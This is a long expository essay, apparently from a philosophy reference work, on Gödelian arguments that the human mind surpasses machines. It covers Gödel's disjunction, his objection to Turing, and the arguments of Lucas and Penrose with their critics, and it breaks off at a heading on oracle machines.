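1. By assumption, people can demonstrate exactly the theorems of F, so F and K coincide.
2. Everything that people can demonstrate is true, so F is sound and therefore consistent.
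3. By the second incompleteness theorem, F does not prove Con(F), the sentence expressing its consistency.
4. Con(F) is true and F is sound, so F does not prove its negation either.
5. Since F and K coincide, people can demonstrate neither Con(F) nor its negation.

Con(F) is equivalent to the statement that a certain Diophantine problem has the answer yes. So if a finite rule produces all the evident axioms, there is a Diophantine problem that no humanly possible proof can settle. Gödel concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

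If no machine can match subjective mathematics, then every machine that lists only propositions people can demonstrate misses infinitely many of them. If a machine missed only finitely many, someone could add those to its instructions and get a machine that lists them all.

Gödel remarked that both halves of the disjunction may be true, which leaves three possibilities. To see how both could hold, suppose a reasoner can always tell whether a program halts and otherwise reasons mechanically. No machine could match this reasoner, since no machine can solve the halting problem. But a variant of the earlier argument about the program d shows that some programs halt on every input even though this reasoner cannot prove that they do. The statement that a program halts on every input is equivalent to a Diophantine problem of Gödel's type, with the input as a parameter. The reasoner would therefore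 surpass every machine and still face absolutely unsolvable problems. The disjunction excludes only a mind that is equivalent to a machine and can solve every Diophantine problem.

### The premises of the argument

Gödel moved from a "finite rule" to a "finite machine" with the words "that is to say", and by a finite machine he meant a Turing machine. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, observes that the lecture does not explain why a machine with a finite number of parts should be equivalent to a Turing machine. The argument depends on the Church-Turing thesis. If people could follow a finite rule that no Turing machine could follow, that rule might produce all the evident axioms without the incompleteness theorems applying to it. Few people doubt the thesis, and it is probably the safest of Gödel's premises. But it is not a theorem, so "mathematically established"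 is slightly too strong.

He also needed to connect axioms to theorems. A machine that lists the evident axioms lists everything people can demonstrate only if people reason from those axioms by mechanical rules. This is reasonable for ordinary logic, since Gödel had proved in his 1929 doctoral thesis that mechanical rules can derive whatever follows logically from given axioms. But for F and K to coincide, people must also be able to demonstrate everything that these rules yield. Only an idealised mathematician could do this, because, as Koellner notes, most logically valid formulas have more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe.

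The disjunction holds without this second requirement. Suppose that some machine lists everything people can demonstrate, whether or not they can follow enormous proofs, and that all of it is true. By the earlier argument, there is then a program d that never halts, but the machine does not list this fact. The machine also does not list the statement that d halts, because that statement is false. So people can demonstrate neither statement, and whether d halts is an absolutely unsolvable problem.

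This version requires that people demonstrate only truths. If people can draw all the logical consequences of what they accept, the premise can be weakened to consistency, because Rosser's version of the first theorem then applies. But some premise of this kind is necessary. If people could demonstrate a contradiction and everything that follows from it, they could demonstrate every statement. A machine could match them by printing every statement, and no statement would be undecidable for them, so both halves of the disjunction would be false.

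Gödel used "demonstrable" to mean knowable as true, and since nobody can know a falsehood, whatever is demonstrable is true by definition. This protects the disjunction from the objection that mathematicians make mistakes, but it also takes subjective mathematics further from the proofs they actually write. A machine that imitated those proofs perfectly would reproduce their errors, so it would not be a machine for subjective mathematics in Gödel's sense.

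Finally, the disjunction assumes that statements about all whole numbers are meaningful. A very strict finitist, who accepts only particular statements such as 2 + 2 = 4, could reject the disjunction, though Gödel doubted that anyone could hold this position consistently. He thought the result did not otherwise depend on a philosophy of mathematics. Intuitionists, the followers of Brouwer, can accept it as the conditional that if a finite rule produces all the evident axioms, then there are absolutely unsolvable problems. Koellner has since formally proved the disjunction from explicit axioms about truth and human provability.

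### From the disjunction to the superiority of the mind

To conclude that the mind surpasses every machine, one must also deny that absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems exist, as Gödel did. Hao Wang, a logician who recorded their conversations, reported in 1974 that Gödel agreed with Hilbert that no question of number theory is undecidable for the human mind. In a passage that Barcsák quotes, Gödel argued that human reason would otherwise be "utterly irrational by asking questions it cannot answer" while insisting that only reason can answer them.

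With this premise the inference is valid, and it does not rely further on the second theorem. If people can solve every Diophantine problem of Gödel's type, they can demonstrate every true statement of the form "p never halts". A machine that matched them would list all the programs that never halt, and no machine can do that without also listing some that do halt.

The premise is much less secure than the disjunction. It is a claim about infinitely many problems, and people have solved only finitely many. Gödel's reason for it expresses an ideal of rationality, but even a perfectly clear question is not guaranteed to have a provable answer. The logician George Boolos wondered why there should not be unsolvable questions even in arithmetic. In a 1972 note, Gödel allowed that one version of his first theorem might be taken as a sign that the mind cannot decide some questions, although he thought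 that unexplored axioms of set theory counted against this reading.

According to Koellner, Gödel was convinced that the mind cannot be mechanised and that human reason can reach all mathematical truths, but he did not believe that he could establish either. He told Wang that if someone resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". The preface to *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (Studia Semiotyczne, 2020) attributes to him the belief that both halves of the disjunction are true. This is hard to reconcile with his agreement with Hilbert that no mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable.

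### The brain as a finite machine

Gödel believed that both halves of the disjunction count against materialism, for different reasons. He argued that if the mind surpasses every machine, its working cannot be reduced to that of the brain, which appears to be "a finite machine with a finite number of parts", the neurons and their connections. This seems to require some form of vitalism, the view that living things involve something beyond physical mechanism. He claimed support from leading physiologists of the brain and nerves, who denied that mental processes could be explained purely mechanistically.

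Gödel kept to this position in his conversations with Wang. He thought it very likely that the brain works basically like a digital computer, and he called the doctrine that there is no mind separate from matter a "prejudice of our time". He predicted that science would disprove this doctrine, perhaps by finding that the brain has too few nerve cells to carry out the mind's observable operations. That would be an empirical discovery about the brain, and the incompleteness theorems give no reason to expect it.

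Sieg lists three assumptions that Gödel needs besides the incompleteness theorems: that there are no Diophantine problems the mind cannot solve, that brains are finite machines with finitely many parts, and that such machines are Turing machines. Sieg considers all three controversial. He doubts that a brain has a fixed structure and a fixed program as a Turing machine does. He also notes that Gödel used "the human mind" to mean something more general than any individual's mind, so it is unclear why one particular brain should have to account for it.

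A brain with a fixed number of neurons, each with finitely many states, has only finitely many states as a whole, so without outside storage it cannot do everything that a Turing machine with an unlimited tape can. The mathematician in Gödel's argument has unlimited time and memory and so surpasses any real brain, but an idealised computer does too. To learn anything about materialism, we would have to compare the idealised mathematician with a brain idealised in the same way, and it is not obvious what such a brain could do.

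Even if brains are equivalent to Turing machines, a materialist can argue from the disjunction in the opposite direction. If the mind is the working of the brain, then the mind is equivalent to a machine, and so some Diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable. This inference is as good as Gödel's. The choice between them depends on whether one is more confident that the brain produces all our mathematics or that humans could solve every Diophantine problem.

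### Unsolvable problems and Platonism

Gödel argued that if there are absolutely unsolvable problems, mathematics cannot be merely our own creation. A creator necessarily knows all the properties of its creations, because they have only the properties it gave them. So mathematical objects and facts, or at least something in them, must exist independently of our acts and decisions. Gödel called this view Platonism, or realism about mathematics.

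An obvious objection is that people often fail to understand what they have made. Post wrote the rules of tag in a few lines but could not predict what they would do. Gödel considered a similar case, that we build machines whose behaviour we cannot predict in every detail. He replied that we build them from existing material, not out of nothing. If mathematics is similar, it too has an objective basis that we did not create.

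The reply has some force, because although Post chose the rules of tag, he could not choose whether a given string would die out under them. But this implies only that there are objective facts about what follows from our rules. Someone could accept that without believing that numbers and sets exist as objects in a realm of their own.

Gödel thought there were good reasons for Platonism whichever half of the disjunction is true. One was that mathematicians cannot make theorems true at will. Another was that some statements about whole numbers can be proved only with the concept of a set of whole numbers. If we had invented the numbers, he said, it would be very strange if we had to invent further objects to find out which properties we had given the numbers.

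In a footnote, Gödel stated his conclusion from absolutely unsolvable problems more cautiously, saying only that mathematical objects and theorems are as independent of our free choices as the physical world is. He left open whether these objects are in nature, in the human mind or in neither. So even if such problems support Platonism in this sense, they do not count against a materialist account of the mind, and someone could accept Gödel's whole argument about them and still believe that mathematicians are machines.

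## Gödel's objection to Turing: the mind's states may grow without limit

Gödel relied on Turing's definition of a machine for his disjunction, and he never stopped praising the definition. But in a short note from around 1970 he accused Turing of a philosophical error. Gödel believed that Turing had assumed the mind has only finitely many states in order to prove that it can do no more than a machine. The assumption comes from section 9 of Turing's 1936 paper, which defends the claim that his machines can compute whatever a person can compute by following rules.

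### A person computing by rule

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing asked what such a person can do when computing a number. He imagined paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, and then replaced it with a single row of squares, since he thought that computation never needs the second dimension. He broke the work into steps so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further.

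A person can take in only a little at a time, so Turing assumed limits on how many squares they can observe at once and how far their attention can move in one step. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. A reader looking up Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper would have to compare the digits one by one, perhaps ticking them off in pencil, to be sure they had the right one.

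The number of different symbols must also be finite. If there were infinitely many, Turing argued, some would differ "to an arbitrarily small extent". Among infinitely many marks, each drawn in a square of the same size, some would be too similar for the eye to tell apart. The restriction matters little, because people can use a sequence of symbols instead of a new symbol, as they do when they write large numbers.

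The person's next step depends on the symbols they observe and on what Turing called their *state of mind*. Someone adding two long numbers column by column, for example, has to remember whether to carry a 1, so they need only two states of mind, "carrying" and "not carrying", however long the numbers are. Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind "need be taken into account", for the same kind of reason that he limited the number of symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the person would confuse them. He added that this limit does not seriously affect computation either, because a person can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more symbols down.

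On these assumptions, each step changes one symbol or moves the person's attention a short distance, and may change their state of mind. The observed symbols and the current state of mind determine which step the person takes and which state follows. A machine with one condition for each state of mind can therefore be built to do the same work.

Turing also gave a version of the argument that replaces states of mind with written notes. Suppose the person stops after every step and forgets the work. To continue later, they must leave a note with instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. At each stage, the note and the symbols on the tape together determine the next note and the next symbols. If an axiom in a logical calculus can express the rule that connects one stage to the next, a machine can write down the stages in turn and so compute the number.

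This version needs a single rule, fixed in advance, that leads from each note to the next. It does not seem to need a limit on the number of different notes, since a machine can produce longer and longer ones.

### The note of 1972

In a note headed "A philosophical error in Turing's work", printed in *Intuition and Ingenuity* (Chen, 2022), Gödel wrote that Turing's argument is supposed to show that "mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical procedures". He called it inconclusive because Turing had disregarded the fact that the mind, in its use, is "not static, but constantly developing". As people use abstract terms, he argued, they understand them more and more precisely and come to understand more of them.

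Gödel thought that although the number and precision of these terms may be finite at each stage, both may "converge toward infinity" as the process continues, and so may the number of distinguishable states of mind. There may also be systematic methods of bringing this about. If so, people might be able to follow a procedure that no Turing machine can carry out.

The objection is probably older than the note. Cassou-Noguès (2008), in *Gödel et la thèse de Turing*, describes a sheet from late 1963 on which Gödel copied out Turing's remark about states of mind and surrounded it with arrows. In a draft from about the same time, Gödel wrote that infinitely many mental states contradict the finitude of the human mind "as little as would eternal life". An immortal person could have infinitely many different experiences, but only finitely many by any given date.

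Turing's point about confusion is a good one if all the states must fit within fixed limits, like marks in a square. If the square could grow, it would have room for infinitely many marks that are easy to tell apart. Gödel thought the mind could grow in this way but the brain, as a kind of digital computer, could not. He told Wang that Turing's argument would be valid if the mind were nothing more than such a brain, so his objection depends on his rejection of materialism. Books let people store more than their brains can hold, but this doesn't give a materialist grounds for the same objection, because a Turing machine has its tape for that purpose.

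### Stronger and stronger axioms of infinity

Gödel's example of mental growth comes from set theory. An *axiom of infinity* is a statement that there are sets of at least a certain infinite size. The simplest one, a standard axiom of set theory, is that there is an infinite set, such as the set of all whole numbers. The other standard axioms do not imply this, because they would all be true if there were only finite sets. Using the set of whole numbers, one can prove that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of it and therefore consistent, which cannot be proved from those axioms alone.

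A stronger axiom says that there is an *inaccessible cardinal*. A cardinal is the size of a set. Finite sets never lead to an infinite one by certain standard operations: a finite set has only finitely many subsets, and combining finitely many finite sets gives another finite set. An inaccessible cardinal κ is larger than the size of the set of whole numbers, and smaller sets fail to reach it in the same way:

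- A set with fewer than κ members has fewer than κ subsets.
- Combining fewer than κ sets, each with fewer than κ members, gives a set with fewer than κ members.

If such a κ exists, the sets built up in fewer than κ levels together satisfy all the standard axioms of set theory. Standard set theory with the new axiom therefore proves that standard set theory is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, standard set theory cannot prove this alone unless it is inconsistent. Its consistency is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts, so an axiom about an enormous set settles a question about a computation. The stronger system cannot prove its own consistency either, but its consistency becomes provable if we add an axiom that a second, larger inaccessible cardinal exists.

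Sieg reports that Gödel wrote in 1947 that such axioms are only "the natural continuation" of the axioms of infinity that set theorists already had, so he did not regard them as arbitrary additions. Gödel also thought it possible that the present axioms, together with some true assertion about the size of the universe of sets, decide every proposition that set theory can express.

Set theorists have acquired new concepts and axioms over time, but it is much less clear that a machine could not have done the same. A simple program can print "there is at least one inaccessible cardinal", "there are at least two", and so on for ever. Set theorists have also proposed much stronger axioms, but a program could list any finite number of those as well. The example would support Gödel only if mathematicians could keep recognising true axioms that no single program lists in full, and nobody has shown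 that they can.

### The version that Wang printed

Wang published another version of the note in his 1974 book *From Mathematics to Philosophy*. Cassou-Noguès finds this version clearer than the 1972 text. It attributes to Turing the assumption that "a finite mind is capable of only a finite number of distinguishable states". It also says that each new axiom of infinity expresses a new idea or insight, and that the basic concepts of mathematics develop in a similar way. The modern concept of a set, on which sets are built up in levels, had become clear only in the previous few decades. Gödel expected other concepts to follow, such as a concept of class that can apply to itself.

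In this version Gödel suggested that there may be systematic methods of "accelerating, specializing, and uniquely determining" the mind's development, for example "by asking the right questions on the basis of a mechanical procedure". Sieg admits that he does not fully understand these remarks, but thinks it is at least clear that asking the right questions takes mathematical experience, that a mechanical procedure may contain part of this experience, and that the answers may involve new abstract terms. Perhaps Gödel had in mind something like a machine working out consequences of the present axioms, after which mathematicians see which questions remain open and find a new axiom by thinking about them. On this reading, a machine could not take the last step.

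Gödel wanted this development to be as definite as a calculation. In a draft that Cassou-Noguès quotes, he required the result and intermediate stages of a well-defined procedure to depend "only on the initial elements and on no other circumstance". Lucky guesses and sudden inspirations would therefore not count unless everyone who followed the procedure correctly had them at the same point.

Gödel admitted that nobody had such a procedure. In the 1972 note he wrote that mathematicians were far from understanding the formation of axioms of infinity well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure. He thought it would take "a substantial advance in our understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics" to construct one that people could carry out and that would compute a function no Turing machine can compute. In the 1974 version, he wrote that it would take a much deeper understanding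 of the basic operations of the mind. The two requirements are related, because Gödel had studied Edmund Husserl's phenomenology and, as Cassou-Noguès explains, took it to be a way of clarifying concepts by reflecting on our own acts of thought when we use them.

Chen reports that Stephen Kleene, one of the founders of computability theory, called Gödel's idea "pie in the sky". Kleene insisted that one person must be able to describe an algorithm completely to another, in a finite message, before either uses it. Chen answers that this misses the point, because Gödel accepted Turing's definition of an algorithm and was looking for something else. That is fair, but Kleene's demand shows how difficult it would be to find what Gödel wanted, because if a finite set of instructions determines every result, it is hard to see why a machine could not follow them.

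Gödel answered that the instructions might contain abstract terms that one has to understand. Cassou-Noguès objects that a procedure that relies on meaning is not necessarily beyond machines. Even if people choose axioms by thinking about their meaning, a machine might print the same ones by following rules about symbols alone.

Having infinitely many states would not by itself put the mind beyond the reach of a machine. Someone who counts for ever and always remembers the current number goes through infinitely many states, but a machine can produce the same numbers. But Cassou-Noguès points out that a device with infinitely many states and an infinite list of instructions can compute any function on the whole numbers, since the list could simply contain all the answers. No human being could write or understand such a list, so it is no use as a procedure. According to Chen, Wang argued in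 1993 that the number of states matters less than whether the mind develops in a computable way, since a machine that keeps modifying itself might match the mind at every stage.

All this would be a serious problem if Gödel were trying to prove that the mind surpasses every machine, but in his note he argues only that Turing's argument is inconclusive. In another draft he wrote that "mere logical possibilities are sufficient to disprove the conclusiveness of an argument". This is correct, and if Turing had claimed to prove that no mental procedure goes beyond a machine, he would have needed to rule out the possibility Gödel described.

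### Whether Gödel misread Turing

In 1936 Turing was analysing what people do when they calculate by rule, and he made no such claim. He counted only the states of mind that matter for this work, and people might have infinitely many others. Sieg argues that Turing did not intend to show what Gödel attributed to him, and that carrying out a mechanical procedure should not involve any growth in understanding. A clerk who switches to a better way of doing a calculation is no longer following the original rules. This fits what Shagrir's *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* describes as the dominant account of the 1936 work, that Turing and Church wanted to characterise the functions a human computer can compute.

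Section 9 contains a passage close to Gödel's view. Let δ be the sequence whose nth figure is 1 if n encodes a machine that prints digits for ever, and 0 otherwise. Turing had proved that no machine can compute δ. But he remarked that, for all anyone knew, it might be possible to calculate as many figures of δ as one likes, though not by a uniform process. After enough figures, Turing wrote, "an essentially new method is necessary" to obtain more. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, takes him to be considering mathematicians who keep inventing new methods as they need them. If that is right, Turing had allowed for the kind of development that Gödel said Turing had disregarded "completely".

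Gödel's reading has some support. Turing begins his paper by describing the computable numbers as those whose decimals are "calculable by finite means", and Cassou-Noguès notes that this could cover more than mechanical calculation. If people could follow a finite procedure that depended on understanding, they might calculate a number that no Turing machine can. The logician Wilfrid Hodges (1998), in *Turing's philosophical error?*, similarly takes Gödel to be suggesting that people might *compute* some things by mental procedures that they cannot compute by mechanical ones. On this interpretation, Gödel was at least disputing a claim about computation, which is the subject of Turing's paper. But Turing's examples are all of people working by rule, and Gödel had called mechanical procedures "finite" until 1964.

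Gödel's note is more useful as a warning to Turing's readers, because he was right that the Church-Turing thesis does not imply that mental processes are computational. Copeland calls the mistake of inferring this the "Church-Turing fallacy". The blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* gives an example from a 2006 encyclopedia, whose entry on artificial intelligence says that if the thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes".

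### How Gödel could accept Turing's definition

In 1963 Gödel wrote that Turing's work had made possible a "precise and unquestionably adequate" definition of a formal system. It seems odd that he trusted the definition if he thought the argument for it contained an error.

One explanation, which Chen attributes to the logician Solomon Feferman, is that Gödel rejected the argument about states of mind but accepted the one about notes of instructions. Chen finds this artificial, because Turing presented the second argument as a modification of the first and Gödel did not single out either. But the version that Wang printed refers to page 250 of Turing's paper, where Turing gives the argument about states of mind.

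Shagrir has proposed another explanation, which Chen also reports. On this view, Gödel admired Turing's analysis of calculation but saw no need to base it on the limits of human memory, because the rules of a formal system are finite and mechanical by definition, however much people can remember.

Cassou-Noguès supports a similar view with evidence from Gödel's papers. In 1933, Gödel described rules as mechanical if they depend only on the form of the symbols, not their meaning. He believed that Turing later made this idea precise, and compared the change to seeing an animal first from far away and then from nearby. The rules of a formal system are mechanical in this sense, so Turing's definition applies to them whether or not people can also follow non-mechanical rules. Gödel made this point in 1964, writing that whether finite non-mechanical procedures exist "has nothing whatsoever to do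 with the adequacy of the definition".

People who apply fixed rules to symbols only have to remember where they are in the rules, which requires only finitely many states of mind, even if the mind is capable of infinitely many. Gödel could therefore accept Turing's assumption for formal work and reject it for the mind in general without contradicting himself. But Turing made the assumption only for formal work, so he did not commit the error Gödel accused him of.

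Chen concludes that Gödel's and Turing's views are complementary but identifies one real disagreement. Turing had said that people can avoid complicated states of mind by writing down more symbols. Gödel would have denied that this is always possible when the state of mind is the understanding of an abstract concept. Set theorists can write down every axiom they currently accept, but Gödel believed that their understanding of what a set is could lead them to further axioms that do not follow from the written ones.

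## Lucas and Penrose: outdoing any machine offered as a model of the mind

Gödel could conclude from his disjunction that the mind surpasses any machine only by assuming that people can solve every Diophantine problem. Lucas thought he could do without this assumption. A person is not a particular machine if the person can do even one thing that the machine cannot, and Lucas believed that the machine's Gödel sentence always provides such a thing. He was responding to a 1950 paper in which Turing defended the idea of thinking machines, and he first presented his argument to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959.

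### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has only finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions.
2. Someone can write these down as rules and axioms. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of the resulting formal system.
3. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
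4. By the first incompleteness theorem, the system cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
5. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
6. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
7. This reasoning applies to every machine, so mechanism is false.

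Lucas allowed the machine to make random choices, for example by counting how many radium atoms decay in half a minute. This makes no difference to his argument if the machine chooses only between valid steps, because the formal system covers everything the machine could prove, whichever choices it makes.

The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine still follows rules, so Gödel's method applies to it too. This reply is too hasty. A machine could assert "p never halts" for every program p, run all the programs, and withdraw the statement about p if p halts. The statements it never withdraws are exactly the true ones, and no formal system can prove all of those without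 also proving some false ones. But nobody can always tell which of the machine's current statements will survive. Lucas could reasonably have excluded this machine because it guesses where a mathematician would want a proof.

Turing said that a person who catches out a machine scores only a "petty triumph" over that one machine, and cannot triumph over all machines at once. Lucas agreed that the question that catches out the machine was rather trivial, and that machines do many things better than people. He wanted to show that minds and machines are different, and he thought one difference from each machine was enough. In a reply to the statistician I. J. Good, Lucas described the mind as "not effortlessly superior, but incontrovertibly unequal".

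### The mechanist moves first

Lucas compared the argument to a game in which the mechanist, who believes the mind is a machine, has the first turn. The mechanist says, "You are machine M₁," and hands over its instructions. Lucas works out its Gödel sentence, G₁, and answers, "I can see that G₁ is true, but M₁ cannot prove it, so I am not M₁." The mechanist adds G₁ to the machine's axioms and says, "Then you are M₂, which can prove G₁." Lucas works out the Gödel sentence of M₂ and makes the same reply. After a few more rounds, the mechanist builds a machine that adds G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on without end. The endless list of axioms comes from a finite rule, so this machine also has a Gödel sentence, which is not on the list.

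In *Satan stultified*, a reply to Benacerraf first published in 1968, Lucas called his argument "a schema of disproof for any particular version of mechanism" and denied that it was a direct proof that the mind is more than a machine. He emphasised that the mechanist must first specify a machine, because otherwise there is nothing to refute. He therefore dismissed as empty Benacerraf's suggestion that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

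The exchange also gave Lucas an answer to Putnam's objection that one must know the machine is consistent before asserting its Gödel sentence. Lucas said he gets this premise from the mechanist. An inconsistent system proves every statement, and Lucas does not assert every statement, so anyone who claims that Lucas is equivalent to M must accept that M is consistent. If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks whether M can prove its Gödel sentence. If it can, M is inconsistent and is no model of Lucas. If it cannot, M leaves at least one statement unproved, so M is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas imagined putting this question to Satan, who would lose with either answer.

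The mechanist could reasonably answer "I don't know", because no general method determines whether a formal system is consistent. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, a 1990 talk, Lucas said that a mechanist who gives this answer "has not done his home-work properly". But someone who had copied Lucas's brain cell by cell would have good evidence that the copy was equivalent to Lucas, even if they had no idea how to work out what it would never prove.

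### A second machine can outdo the first

Benacerraf objected that another machine might also produce the sentence that defeats M₁. He is right, since M₂ proves G₁. Someone who outdoes M₁ has therefore shown only that they are not M₁, and could still be a different machine. Lucas replied by asking "Which other machine?" and claimed that he would outdo that one too as soon as the mechanist specified it.

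People can outdo each other in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a sentence that C. H. Whiteley devised in 1962, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but anyone else can see that it is true and say so. The comparison is imperfect, because a Gödel sentence is about numbers and does not mention the machine by name, but it shows that one reasoner can recognise a truth that another cannot consistently assert, even if both have the same kind of mind.

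To show that he is not a machine, Lucas needs an ability that no machine has. The American philosopher David Lewis tried to identify one in *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969). He took Lucas to be defending a rule of inference that lets one infer, from the sentences a machine lists, that those sentences are consistent. This rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, since any set of true sentences is consistent. Lewis defined *Lucas arithmetic* as everything that follows from the axioms of Peano arithmetic by ordinary logic and this rule. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic has just as much reason to trust Lucas arithmetic.

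If the Peano axioms are true, no machine lists exactly the theorems of Lucas arithmetic. If some machine did, the statement that its output is consistent would be a theorem of Lucas arithmetic by Lewis's rule, so the machine would list it. By the second incompleteness theorem, the output would then be inconsistent, which is impossible if the axioms are true. So if Lucas can produce all of Lucas arithmetic, he is not a machine.

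Lewis saw no reason to believe that Lucas could do this. Applying the rule requires knowing which sentences a given machine lists, and no general method determines that. Some of the proofs are also infinitely long, because the rule can take infinitely many sentences as premises.

Lucas arithmetic contains every true statement of the form "p never halts", where p is a program. To see why, let M be a machine that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic while running p, and prints 0 = 1 if p ever halts. If p never halts, M lists only theorems of Peano arithmetic. Lewis's rule then lets us infer that M's output is consistent, and it follows that p never halts. Someone who could recognise all the theorems of Lucas arithmetic could therefore recognise every program that never halts, and so could tell whenever a Diophantine equation has no solution. This is very close to the assumption that Lucas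 wanted to avoid.

Lucas answered in *Lucas against Mechanism: a rejoinder* (1970) that he does not need the whole of Lucas arithmetic. For each machine, "a single theorem will do", provided he can see that it is true and the machine cannot produce it. He added that the argument "depends essentially on the order of play", because he chooses the theorem only after the mechanist has chosen the machine.

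Lucas would need only one theorem per machine, and every machine that lists only truths misses some theorem of Lucas arithmetic. But he would also have to recognise it as a theorem. If he is a machine, the theorems that machine misses may be ones he cannot verify. Going beyond Peano arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, because many machines go beyond it too.

### A machine that plays Lucas's part

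Lucas seems to have an advantage because he replies to each machine the mechanist proposes, and he stays the same while the machines change. A single machine could do this too, since constructing a Gödel sentence from a table of instructions is a mechanical task. Let R be a machine that normally lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic. When someone claims that R is a certain machine and that this machine is consistent, R constructs the Gödel sentence for what that machine normally proves and prints it. As long as the claims of consistency are true, R prints only truths, and it outdoes M₁, M₂ and all their successors just as Lucas does.

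Suppose someone correctly tells R that it is the machine R. Because R normally proves only the theorems of Peano arithmetic, it responds by printing the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, which is true but is not one of those theorems. By Lucas's reasoning, this output shows that R is not R.

Lewis (1979), in *Lucas Against Mechanism II*, explained what has gone wrong. He promised to take the role of the accuser more seriously than he had ten years earlier, "and that shall be his downfall". If accusations affect what Lucas says, we have to distinguish the arithmetic that he would assert unprompted from the arithmetic that he asserts when someone accuses him of being M. Lewis granted that everything Lucas asserts unprompted is true, that it includes the Peano axioms, and that Lucas responds to the accusation by adding a Gödel sentence for M. Suppose that the accusation is correct. Then M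 also adds this sentence when accused, and the sentence can have either of two meanings:

- It may express the consistency of what M asserts unprompted. In that case it is true, but M can assert it under accusation without any contradiction, as R did.
- It may express the consistency of what M asserts under accusation, which includes the sentence itself. In that case M can assert it only by being inconsistent. But Lucas no longer has a good reason to believe it, because his confidence in his ordinary arithmetic does not extend to the new sentence. If he is M, he has asserted something false.

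The argument seems to work only if the sentence has the first meaning when Lucas justifies it and the second when he claims M cannot produce it. Lewis wrote that, for all we know, Lucas may be a machine of either kind, or perhaps no machine at all.

In the 1990 talk, Lucas discussed a related dilemma from the philosopher Judson Webb. If Lucas has an effective method for defeating any machine, then a machine can follow it too. If he has no such method, it is unclear how he can be sure of winning. Lucas replied that his argument has two parts. One is a "hard negative argument" against each particular machine, which a machine could carry out. The other, which he called "hand-waving", is the claim that an intelligent person who understands how these refutations work can see that one will always be available.

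He compared this to mathematical induction. A sceptic about induction may accept that a statement holds for 0, and that if it holds for one number it holds for the next, yet refuse to conclude that it holds for every number. The rest of us can see that it does, though we can only show the sceptic one case at a time. This fairly describes what it is like to grasp a general pattern. But Peano arithmetic includes induction among its axioms, so a machine can make this particular generalisation. The comparison gives no reason to think that the step from single refutations to "I can defeat every machine" is correct, or that a machine could not take it.

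### Penrose and knowably sound algorithms

Penrose learned about Gödel's theorem in a logic course at Cambridge in 1952–53, when he was a graduate student in algebraic geometry. He had been fairly close to the view that the mind is a computer, but the theorem turned him against it. He presented his argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

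His basic argument applies to mathematicians the earlier reasoning about programs that never halt. Suppose they use an algorithm A to establish statements of the form "p never halts", and know that A is sound. From A they can construct a true statement of this form that A does not produce, and they can see that it is true because they know A is sound. A is therefore not the algorithm they use, contrary to the assumption.

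The argument assumed both that mathematicians use A and that they know A to be sound. The contradiction shows only that these cannot both be true. Penrose therefore concluded only that human mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth". He repeated these words in his reply to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind* (Penrose 1996), and noted that none of the nine had disputed the conclusion.

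They had little reason to, because it is much weaker than the claim that the mind is not a machine. It is even true of some machines, such as the robot that illustrated Post's machine-man, which cannot prove its own program correct. Mathematicians could also be machines if their algorithm were unsound, if it were sound but they could not discover it, or if they could write it down but not establish that it is sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepted Penrose's conclusion and said that so far it "offers no threat to the prospects of artificial intelligence".

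Penrose conceded that these are logical possibilities but found them implausible. He thought that mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing", which is reasoning by steps they understand. If so, they should be able to inspect all their procedures, and it would be strange if they could not recognise them as sound. Chalmers answered that the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain. Some formal system has the same output as such a program, but its rules might be about as complicated as the brain itself. A mathematician can find each line of a proof obvious without being able to inspect the brain process that makes it seem so.

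Penrose also asked how such an algorithm could have evolved. It would have to deal with questions that the standard axioms of set theory leave open, which had no bearing on our remote ancestors' survival. He suggested that natural selection had instead favoured a general ability to understand, which he believed is not computational. Such an ability is a good explanation of how people came to do set theory, but the explanation works equally well if the ability is mechanical.

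According to Doyle, a computer scientist who commented on *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1990, the book's argument also depends on the hypothesis that all mathematicians share one notion of mathematical truth, which does not change as they learn. Otherwise, there might be many algorithms and no single A to refute. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which relies on mathematicians' knowing that their own reasoning is sound. It is meant to show that mathematicians are not machines, rather than only that they do not use an algorithm they could know to be sound.

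Penrose (1990) claimed that mathematical thought is not computational, and inferred that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can properly simulate. He suggested looking for them in a future theory of the gap between quantum and classical physics. He inferred this view of the brain from the Gödelian argument, so it cannot also support that argument.

### Machines with oracles

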